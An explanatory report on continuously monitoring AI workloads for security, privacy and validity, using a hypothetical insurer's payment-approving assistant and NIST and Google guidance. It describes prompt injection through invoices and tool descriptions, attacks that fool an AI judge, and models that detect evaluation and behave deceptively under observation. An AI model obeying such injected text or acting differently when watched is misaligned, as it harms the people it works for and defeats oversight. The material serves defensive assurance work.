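# Continuous security assurance for AI workloads: monitoring security, privacy, validity and reliability

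## What continuous security assurance means for an AI workload

Continuous security assurance is the practice of repeatedly checking a computer service, for as long as people use it, to gain justified confidence that its safeguards still do what the security policy requires. Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) services also have reason to check whether the service protects people's privacy and whether its answers are still suitable for their intended use. A service can pass all three checks at launch and fail any of them months later, sometimes without a change to its code. Most of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes guidance on cybersecurity and AI.

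### The workload and its parts

An AI workload is a running service and everything it depends on: the model, data, prompts (the text that instructs a language model), tools the model can operate, surrounding code and computing infrastructure. A fault in any of these can change what the service does. Grzelak, Olive and Pande give several examples in Google's white paper *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*. A change to training data can matter as much as a change to code, but reviewers cannot easily check a dataset with billions of entries the way they check code. Some model file formats can carry hidden code that may run when a computer loads the file. Open-source libraries bring in their own vulnerabilities.

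A hypothetical insurer uses a predictive model, trained on past claims, to score each new claim for the likelihood of fraud, and staff investigate the claims with high scores. It also uses an assistant built on a language model to read claimants' documents and summarise them for staff. The assistant is allowed to approve small payments without staff approval. The insurer treats the two systems as one workload because both draw on the same claims records.

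| Part | Claims-scoring model | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The insurer's own, trained on past claims | A language model rented from a supplier |
| Data | Claim forms and customer history | Invoices, receipts and medical letters |
| Prompts | None | Standing instructions, including the rules for payment |
| Tools | None | Document search and the payment system |
| Code | Prepares the data and applies the cut-off score | Passes documents in and approvals out |
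| Infrastructure | The insurer's servers | The supplier's cloud service |

The insurer does not control everything listed in that table. The supplier could replace the language model without any change to the insurer's own code. The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (NIST, 2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, warns that the people in charge of one part of an AI system often cannot fully see or control the other parts. An inventory that covers only the insurer's own software would therefore miss some of the most likely sources of change.

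### Assurance and the controls it examines

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as a limit on access or a log of actions. Finding out whether controls work is a separate job from building them. Grzelak and colleagues define security assurance as a cross-functional effort to reach high confidence that an organisation's features, practices, procedures, controls and architecture "accurately mediate and enforce" its security policies. Here, to mediate means to intercept a request and let it through only if the policy allows it. They compare this to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the process that made them.

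NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the agency's main catalogue of safeguards, makes the same distinction. It defines functionality as the strength of the mechanisms the controls provide, and assurance as the measure of confidence in the resulting capability. At the insurer, functionality is the payment system's rule that rejects any approval above a set amount. Assurance is the record showing that a tester tried last night to push through larger sums, split payments and payments in another currency, and failed each time.

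Google divides the work among four functions. Vulnerability management scans for known weaknesses, detection and response looks for attacks that have got past the controls, threat intelligence studies the attackers, and red teaming attacks the organisation's own systems with permission. Each shares its findings with the others. For example, analysts might learn of a new attack technique and pass it to the red team, which tries it on the company's systems. If it works, the vulnerability team writes an automatic test for it, and engineers fix the fault.

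Grzelak and colleagues exclude security policy, compliance and risk assessment from their paper, which limits the definition. Assurance of this kind always judges controls against a policy, without judging whether the policy is right. The insurer could prove that its controls enforce the payment limit even if that limit were ten times too high.

AI also makes repeated tests less useful to the assurance team. Grzelak and colleagues point out that a large language model may give different responses to identical prompts, so a few favourable results are weaker evidence than they would be for other code. If a fault appears at random in one run out of a hundred, three test runs will all miss it about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Testing a sample of ordinary inputs also cannot rule out bad behaviour on an input that an attacker has crafted. Grzelak and colleagues propose more red teaming,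 along with a filter of ordinary, predictable code around the model that engineers can test separately. The insurer therefore has good reason to enforce its payment limit in the payment system as well as in the assistant's instructions.

### How often is continuous?

In a footnote to *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security*, a NIST bulletin of October 2011, Radack explains that "continuous" and "ongoing" mean assessing controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", so monitoring need not be constant. NIST's glossary entry for *continuous monitoring* defines it more briefly as "maintaining ongoing awareness to support organizational risk decisions". The entry also lists a narrower sense, in which automated procedures ensure that nobody circumvents the controls, or track people suspected of misuse. Such automated surveillance can be one part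 of continuous monitoring in the broader sense, alongside a quarterly manual review.

How often to check therefore depends on the decision that the information supports. The assistant can pay out money within seconds, so the insurer may want to check approvals as they happen. With only a yearly audit, managers would learn about losses long after they could have prevented them. A monthly review may be enough for the list of staff who can edit the assistant's instructions, provided that each edit also triggers a check.

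Radack lists monitoring as the last of six steps in NIST's older Risk Management Framework for information systems, which is separate from the AI framework. Monitoring comes after the decision to let a system operate. Fifteen years later, NIST (2026) still included continuous monitoring strategy and roles in its October draft of a security handbook for executives.

### Verification and validation

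In engineering, verification establishes that a system meets its written specification, while validation establishes that it serves its purpose. NIST takes its definition of validation from the international standard ISO 9000, which calls for "objective evidence" that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

The insurer's specification might require the assistant to approve a payment only when the claimant has supplied an invoice below the limit. If a tester runs a thousand cases and the assistant follows the rule in every one, the tester has good evidence for verification. But if claimants often send the same invoice twice and the specification has no rule against paying it twice, the assistant can meet its specification and still pay money that nobody owes. Conversely, someone might install an unapproved version of the model that does the job well. That version would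 fail verification, and the insurer should want to know about it even while the results look good.

Monitoring has to cover both verification and validation, which need different evidence. A computer can verify settings by comparing them with an approved list every few minutes. Validation needs some knowledge of the right answer, which for a suspected fraud may arrive only after months of investigation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls it best practice to keep the people who build and use models separate from those who verify and validate them.

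### The three criteria

The definitions of the criteria come from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework.

*Valid and reliable.* Validity is defined above. Reliability means that the system performs "as required, without failure" over a stated period and under stated conditions. A scoring model that judges fraud well but returns no score for one claim in fifty is valid but unreliable. Because reliability is defined over a period, a test on launch day cannot establish it for the year ahead. NIST notes that organisations often assess both properties of a deployed system through ongoing testing or monitoring. Accuracy and robustness also contribute. Accuracy is closeness to the true or accepted value, and robustness is the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST wants accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the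 expected conditions of use.

*Secure and resilient.* A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes, or at least degrades "safely and gracefully". NIST treats resilience as a part of security, which also includes avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks. An assistant that reads strangers' documents needs protection against unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access, because an attacker can place instructions in the text it reads and make the model obey them (prompt injection). For example, a claimant who is authorised to submit an invoice could make unauthorised use of the assistant by hiding an instruction to approve it in the text.

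*Privacy-enhanced* is the most loosely defined of the three. NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, and names anonymity, confidentiality and control as values that should guide a system's design, development and deployment. It sets no threshold for meeting them, so an organisation has to turn those values into something it can measure. For detail, the chapter refers to NIST's separate Privacy Framework, which NIST (2026) updated to version 1.1 on 8 December 2026.

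Confidentiality appears under both security and privacy, and it would be easy to suppose that a secure system is also a private one. The insurer can meet any two of the criteria and fail the third:

- The workload is secure and protects privacy, but it is not valid. The insurer starts to cover electric cars, whose repairs cost more than those in the past claims, and the scoring model marks honest claims as suspicious. No one has attacked anything and no data has leaked.
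- It is valid and protects privacy, but it is not secure. A former contractor's password for the payment system still works. Every decision so far has been correct and every record is safe, and no test of the assistant's answers would reveal the problem.
- It is valid and secure, but it does not protect privacy. From pharmacy receipts in a travel claim, the assistant infers that the claimant has cancer and puts this in the summary. The payment is correct, and everyone who reads the summary has permission to do so.

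The third case matches an AI risk that NIST identifies, in which a system infers private information that a person never disclosed. It also shows why access logs alone are not enough to determine whether a service respects privacy.

The criteria can also conflict. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows them in its diagram as the base for the other characteristics, so a fraud score that is usually wrong is not trustworthy even if the system is secure. The framework's remaining characteristics are safety, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and fairness with harmful bias managed.

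### The draft successor and the new federal term

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment and called it the successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. The diagram published with the announcement has the same four functions as before: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST could still rename or redefine the criteria that organisations should measure. Version 1.0 remains the latest final version. An organisation that has based its monitoring targets on the three criteria should compare each name and definition with the draft before carrying the targets over.

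"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US federal government's official term for all AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so a reader of a recent federal document could easily misjudge its subject. NIST edited its general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the federal bank regulator, applies the term to credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, much the same uses as the insurer's. Its framework for bank examiners has separate parts for privacy, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing. In November, when NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks, it used the term "Agentic SI Systems" for AI that can take actions. The insurer's assistant, which can approve payments,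 would be one of these.

### The working cycle

In its AI framework, NIST advises testing systems before deployment "and regularly while in operation". The outcomes it lists include monitoring the system's behaviour in production, demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable, and evaluating its security and its privacy risk. In practice the work runs as a cycle of measuring, comparing, deciding, acting and re-testing, though NIST does not prescribe a fixed order of steps.

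Suppose that each week the insurer's staff take 200 claims that the assistant has approved and decide them again without seeing its reasons. When the insurer accepted the current version, staff agreed with 194 of the 200 approvals. That figure is part of the baseline, the measured behaviour of an accepted version. This week they agree with 180. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large, but the number does not show what caused it or what to do next. A manager with the authority to decide must weigh the likely losses against the harm from interrupting the service.

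NIST's options at this point run from recalibrating a system to removing it from use. The manager chooses a step between the two, withdrawing the assistant's power to approve payments but letting it continue to summarise documents. Engineers find that the supplier has changed the language model, and they add worked examples of past claims to the assistant's instructions. The assistant's agreement with staff recovers. The re-test must cover all three criteria, because a repair to one can damage another. If the engineers copied the examples from real files, the instructions now contain claimants' personal details, which the assistant might repeat to a stranger. In that case, they replace the details with invented ones and run the tests again. Once the new version passes, the insurer restores the assistant's power to approve payments and records the results as the next baseline.

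## Deciding whether a one-time assessment is enough

Testing a workload once, before launch, is the cheapest form of assurance, and for some software it can be enough. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, used a language model to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody needs to repeat such a proof unless the code or the proof's assumptions change.

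Five arguments support treating AI workloads differently: the world changes, suppliers change their models, outputs vary between runs, test conditions differ from use, and attackers adapt. A better test before launch would address some of these problems, and a new test after each change would address others.

### The world changes

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured what happens to prediction models that nobody retrains. They took 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, patients' waits at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. On each they trained four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), which made 128 pairs of model and dataset. They then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a launch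 date at random, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a later date, also random. Their measure was a ratio:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at launch

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues saw degradation in 91% of the pairs, even though they left out datasets with abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at first.

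The 91% includes mild declines as well as severe ones. Some of the hospital and weather models kept almost the same error for several years. On one dataset, the neural network predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate. In other cases the median error hardly changed but the gap between the best and worst results widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A company that re-tested such a model every January would always see the same point in the cycle and could miss the bad months.

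Vela and colleagues conclude that this "ageing" is separate from drift in the data. Their evidence for that is weaker, because the relation between inputs and correct outputs can change (concept drift) while the data look steady, and that would also raise the error. They trained the models for the experiment, and none was a language model. Still, the results are directly relevant to a model like the insurer's fraud score. It will probably get worse, and the launch test doesn't show when.

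### Suppliers change their models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results for GPT-4 moved in both directions:

| Task for GPT-4 | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether each of 1,000 numbers is prime | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
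| Write code for 50 easy problems | Runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | Passes the tests | 52% | 70% |
| Answer 1,506 opinion questions | Gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answer multi-step questions through a search program | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sit a US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5's score on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

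The first version of the study was seriously flawed because it tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score on these 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the answer they tended to guess had changed. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which suppliers adjust often and cheaply. They also objected that the coding measure penalised GPT-4 for adding formatting marks around its code.

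Chen and colleagues then revised the study, adding composite numbers and the test with the extra text removed. The figures in the table come from that revision, in which the March version did recognise most composites. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5.

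Even after the criticism, the study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal in three months, though it is poor evidence that the model became less capable. The change in behaviour is what matters to an operator, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a product can break when its underlying model behaves differently. For example, a program that directly runs code written by the model would have failed far more often in June, even though the code itself had improved.

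OpenAI retired these models long ago, so the scores have no bearing on current ones. The March and June models were also separately named versions, so a customer who had chosen the March version would have noticed no change until OpenAI withdrew it, which at that time happened after a few months. The study therefore supports reassessing the model whenever the supplier changes it. Regular tests become necessary when the supplier can make changes without telling its customers.

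### Outputs vary between runs

Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, with randomness set close to zero. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed. The repeated runs were needed to estimate how much of that change was due to chance.

Random variation alone is a weak argument for continuous evaluation, because a larger test before launch can measure the probabilities if they stay the same. But rare faults require very large tests. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs. An assistant that reads a million documents a year would make that mistake about 100 times. Everyday use will therefore expose faults that no affordable launch test can find, as long as someone examines the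 results.

### Test conditions differ from use

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, provides a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic developed and validated the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

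A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases in the Michigan test and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, or about 70 in every 1,000. At these rates, the model would catch about 23 of those 70 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Nobody had compared the model's performance in the same hospital at two dates, so the gap isn't evidence that the model had aged. Part of the gap also came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Results at other hospitals also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic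 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The first version ran silently alongside it, so the two could be compared on the same patients. Across the four sites, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

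All four sites had tuned the new version to local data, but they still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at a score of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the sites had roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. Actual performance may be worse, because these figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of cases at each site.

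Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. Their recommendation is a strong reason to test a workload where people will use it, but a single on-site test would be enough to follow it. It supports repeating the test only if the conditions of use keep changing, for instance when a hospital opens a new ward.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which language models detected that they were being evaluated. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use than in a launch test. A more realistic test would reduce that problem but might not remove it.

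### Attackers adapt, and NIST's proof

Attackers look for whatever the last test missed, unlike weather or stock prices, which do not change in order to defeat a model. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical result that it presented as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The result comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a paper by a senior scientist at the agency. Vassilev (2026) published the final version in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

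Vassilev starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules can derive every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later form of the theorem, from Chaitin (1974), which concerns the length of computer programs. His argument rests on these assumptions:

- An organisation has a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones.
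- Its guardrails, meaning all the safeguards that enforce the policy, act together as a "checker". The checker confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
- Everything an AI system does is computation, so both statements and proofs are strings of symbols.
- In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front.

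The proof then takes five steps:

1. Choose a whole number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. As there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
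4. This search program is short. The number n takes up only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. When n is a million, for example, writing it down takes 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output x, then a program shorter than n bits would have produced x, and the statement that the checker had just confirmed would be false. The checker confirms only true statements, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many prompts, and the checker cannot confirm it for any of them.

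Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of forbidden prompts is finite. Vassilev covers this in a separate theorem with two cases. In the first, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of them and the checker never confirms it. This case satisfies the theorem as he writes it but contains no unprovable truth. In the second, at least one forbidden prompt needs a longer program, and the search argument works as before. He adds that length limits are now so large that no organisation could try every prompt.

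Vassilev concludes from these theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This conclusion is an interpretation, because the unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter does not need to know that to block the prompt. The theorem would apply even to a filter that rejected every prompt, though that filter would stop every attack. The practical conclusion needs a further premise, that no finite set of rules can block every harmful request and still let useful ones through. Vassilev supports this premise with examples of ambiguous language, such as a question about how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. He also points to the large and growing number of known attacks. This evidence is persuasive, but it is empirical and not part of the proof.

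Even if one accepts the conclusion, several things do not follow from it:

- It does not determine how often to monitor. No quantity in the proof corresponds to a day or a month.
- It does not make monitoring sufficient. Vassilev counts monitoring tools, including those that detect drift and anomalies, among the guardrails, so the same limit applies to them.
- It does not give the number of successful prompts or the effort needed to find one. Vassilev stresses that the proof contains no recipe for attackers.
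- It does not mean that every safeguard can fail. Gödel's theorem leaves many useful properties open to proof, including those that Anthropic and Theorem proved for the 123 libraries. Nor can any wording in an invoice change the limit that the insurer's payment system enforces.

Repairing the guardrails does not remove the limit either. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) had already compared adversarial examples to unprovable sentences. Developers can add a missed attack to a model's training data, much as mathematicians can add an unprovable sentence to their axioms, but the enlarged system will have another unprovable sentence.

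Vassilev's remedy is therefore to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Red teams keep looking for new attacks, engineers update the guardrails against whatever they find, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Whether a defender can achieve that goal depends on the value of the target and the cost of an attack, neither of which is part of the proof. The proof adds modestly to the strong practical case for repeated assessment by showing that no assessment can certify that no prompt will ever succeed.

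### What practitioners reported to NIST

Rao and colleagues, working at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, studied how organisations monitor AI systems after launch and what gets in their way. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (They also give a total of more than 250, which does not match.) They collected 87 papers as well. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team applied the same categories to excerpts from the papers. There were six kinds of monitoring:

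| Category | What it checks | A difficulty the study records |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Reliable correct answers are often missing |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality | Users ignore requests for feedback |
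| Security | Whether the system resists attacks and misuse | Models may behave deceptively under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and directives | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Few accepted measures of benefit exist |

None of the six categories is devoted to privacy, which appears mostly as something that monitoring may harm. Other difficulties affected every category. Participants had no trusted standards to follow, and each use seemed to require its own measures. Suppliers released new features faster than staff could review them, and companies had little incentive to share information about incidents. Participants also mentioned the cost of computing and human review, and the shortage of qualified people.

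The study is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weaker evidence that monitoring is worthwhile. Rao and colleagues report agreement that monitoring is needed, but the organisers of the two smaller workshops had invited people for their knowledge of monitoring, and nobody measured whether monitored systems caused less harm. The participants also had not settled how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

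### The case against continuous evaluation

The most obvious objection to continuous monitoring is its cost. Every check uses computing power or staff time, and some workshop participants said that organisations avoid monitoring because of the expense. Whether monitoring is worth the expense depends on how much damage a fault would do if nobody noticed it.

Suppose that each check of the insurer's assistant costs $2,000, that two faults a year appear at random times, and that each fault costs the insurer $10,000 a day until a check finds it. If every check finds any fault present and staff repair it at once, a fault lasts on average half the interval between checks.

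| Interval | Cost of checks per year | Expected losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | $730,000 | $10,000 | $740,000 |
| Weekly | $104,000 | $70,000 | $174,000 |
| Monthly | $24,000 | $304,000 | $328,000 |
| Yearly | $2,000 | $3,650,000 | $3,652,000 |

On these figures, checking only once a year costs more than it saves, but daily checks cost more than four times as much as weekly ones. The objection therefore holds against constant, expensive testing but not against regular testing at a sensible interval. It still has some force because an organisation rarely knows the rate of faults at launch, and none of the studies above compared organisations that monitor continuously with similar ones that do not. One reasonable response is to check often at first and less often once there is a record of stability.

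A second objection is that monitors often lack ground truth, the correct answers to compare outputs with. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such answers as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". At the insurer, nobody may ever investigate a claim with a low fraud score. Retraining has the same problem, since Vela and colleagues point out that it needs a constant supply of recent correct answers. Besides having staff decide a sample of claims again, the insurer can submit invented claims whose correct outcome it already knows. Checks of passwords, settings and payment limits don't need ground truth. These methods cover much of the monitoring, but if the correct answers never become available, monitoring can detect that a system has changed without showing that it has become wrong.

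Organisations also tend to measure what is easy to measure, which workshop participants called the streetlight effect. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-4's coding got worse by one measure and better by the other, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. An operator whose software runs the code automatically needs to count the code that works as delivered, while one whose programmers copy it by hand needs to count the code that works after cleaning. The best protection is therefore to choose measures based on the intended use before looking at what the monitoring software records. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to control it. This problem is harder to address, and it is a reason to keep some test cases hidden from the people judged by the score.

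The most troubling objection is that monitoring can create false confidence. One workshop participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Managers who see no warnings on a monitoring screen may cut back on human review or give the system more powers. Vela and colleagues' models, whose median error held steady while the spread of errors widened, would have looked healthy on such a screen. An organisation can test its monitoring by deliberately introducing harmless faults and counting how many it catches. It should also list what nobody is checking. Relying on a single launch test carries the same danger, because an old certificate can be just as falsely reassuring and produces no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

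### When periodic re-assessment is enough

Most of the evidence counts against a single assessment, and much less of it requires constant measurement. Re-assessment at fixed intervals, with an extra one after each known change, is enough when all of these conditions hold:

- The organisation controls every part of the workload or hears about changes in advance. It can keep using one version of the model until it has tested the next.
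- The inputs come from a stable source, and past results show a steady error over a period much longer than the planned interval. The checks fall at different times of year.
- Outsiders cannot put text in front of the model, or the model has no secrets and no powers that would reward an attack.
- A fault that lasted for the whole interval would cause only small losses, and the organisation could reverse them.

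A person who reviews every output before it takes effect can make up for some weakness in the second and fourth conditions, if they have the time and knowledge to disagree.

The insurer's document assistant fails at least two of the four conditions, because it reads strangers' documents and can approve payments. The fraud score comes closer to meeting them, but new kinds of claim can make it wrong, and a mistake may harm an honest customer. A third system, which sorts the insurer's archive of closed claims by topic, could meet all four. It runs on the insurer's own server, reads a collection that does not change, and affects no payments. If a fault appeared once in ten years and cost $100 a day until a check found it, and each check cost $2,000, the expected total would be about $3,800 a year with yearly checks and about $104,000 with weekly checks.

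## Extending existing cybersecurity controls to models, data and tools

An organisation that decides to keep checking an AI workload seldom has to start from nothing. Its security team probably monitors servers, accounts and software already, and much of that work carries over to models and data. US federal agencies have had a guide to it for fifteen years: NIST's Special Publication 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, by Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues (2011). Its aim is to let an organisation see what it owns, which threats and weaknesses it faces, and whether its controls work. (Cloud suppliers to the government must also follow the monitoring rules of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services.)

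### Six steps that security teams already follow

Radack summarises the guide as six steps. None of them is specific to AI, and the insurer could apply them to its claims workload as follows:

1. *Define* a strategy that reflects how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The insurer can live with a few mistaken small payments a month, but not with a leaked medical letter.
2. *Establish* a programme by choosing what to measure, how often, and with what equipment. The insurer already counts failed logins. It adds the number of documents the assistant opens per claim and the number of edits to its instructions.
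3. *Implement* the programme and collect the data, automatically where possible. The existing scanners keep running, and a new nightly job compares the fraud model's file with the approved one.
4. *Analyse and report* the findings. An analyst who sees the assistant opening twice as many documents as usual may need the payment records before deciding what it means.
5. *Respond* by reducing the risk, accepting it, avoiding it, or sharing it with someone else. The insurer could lower the payment limit, tolerate the losses, switch the payment function off, or negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for some of the damage.
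6. *Review and update* the programme. If the insurer has connected the assistant to a new customer database since the last review, the team may find that no log covers it.

The guide also divides the work among three levels: the whole organisation, each business process, and each information system. This helps with AI because one rented model often serves several departments. If the supplier changes the model behind the claims assistant, the same change may affect the insurer's customer chat and its recruitment software. If only the claims team receives the report, the other two departments would have to discover the problem themselves.

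### Four security functions, applied to AI

The six steps do not specify what to look for. Google's four assurance functions, introduced in the first section, help fill that gap, and Grzelak and colleagues describe how Google has expanded each one.

Google's vulnerability scans now also cover the systems that store AI data, the systems that train and test models, and the recipes for preparing data. Automatic scans for common faults leave the red team free to look for unusual ones. However, scanners work from lists of published flaws, and no such list exists for the inputs that can fool a particular model, such as forged invoices.

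Detection and response teams look for signs such as unusual traffic, unexpected file changes and attempts to steal a model. To recognize these signs, they need to know what normal use looks like. If the insurer's assistant usually opens 40 claim files an hour and one night opens 4,000, the team can raise an alarm from an ordinary access log, and the analyst doesn't need to know how language models work.

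Threat intelligence staff now also study how attackers feed bad data to models in training and craft inputs that a model will misjudge. Grzelak and colleagues want red team exercises to cover the whole product, because parts that pass their own tests can still be insecure in combination. For example, the insurer's payment system may correctly accept the assistant's approvals, and the assistant may correctly summarise invoices, but together they could let anyone who can send an invoice steal money. The exercises also test whether the response team notices the attack.

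When a red team finds an attack that sometimes works, someone has to repeat it many times to measure how often it succeeds. Grzelak and colleagues suggest using a second AI model to judge the answers, since people cannot read thousands of them. They add that an attacker may be able to pass hostile text through the first model to the judge, which would make a failed test look like a pass. It is therefore sensible to have staff check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

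### An inventory and a bill of materials

All four functions depend on a list of what the workload contains. Many software teams keep a bill of materials, which records every component in a program and its version. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the security team can use the list to find every affected program within minutes. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets, prompts and tools.

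| Component | What the insurer records | Change it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Version, file fingerprint, and the data and code that produced it | Someone replaces or retrains the model |
| Rented language model | Supplier, exact version name and withdrawal date | The supplier moves customers to a new version |
| Past claims used for training | Source, period covered and staff who can edit them | Someone alters or adds records |
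| Assistant's instructions | Full text, with the author and date of each edit | An edit loosens the payment rules |
| Payment tool | Permissions, limits and the description the model reads | The tool gains new powers |
| Open-source libraries | Names and versions | A researcher publishes a flaw in one of them |

The insurer can fill in most of this table from its own records. It relies on the supplier for details of the rented model, and probably cannot learn what data the model was trained on.

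Tool descriptions need the same protection as code. Many assistants use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives the model a description of each tool in ordinary language. An attacker who can change that description can put instructions in it, which is a form of prompt injection. Grzelak and colleagues recommend allowing only a fixed list of tools, checking every description, and using identities that link each action by an AI agent to the person it acted for. With such a link, a reviewer at the insurer could see from the log which claims handler the assistant opened a file for, and ask the handler why.

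### Access to weights and data

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour, so an attacker can steal the model by copying them or change what it does by editing them. Organisations can protect weights as they would any valuable file, by restricting who can open them and logging each time somebody reads, copies or replaces them. The same controls apply to training data. Grzelak and colleagues single out in-house tools for cleaning and selecting data, because these often lack strong security and let whoever controls them alter the dataset.

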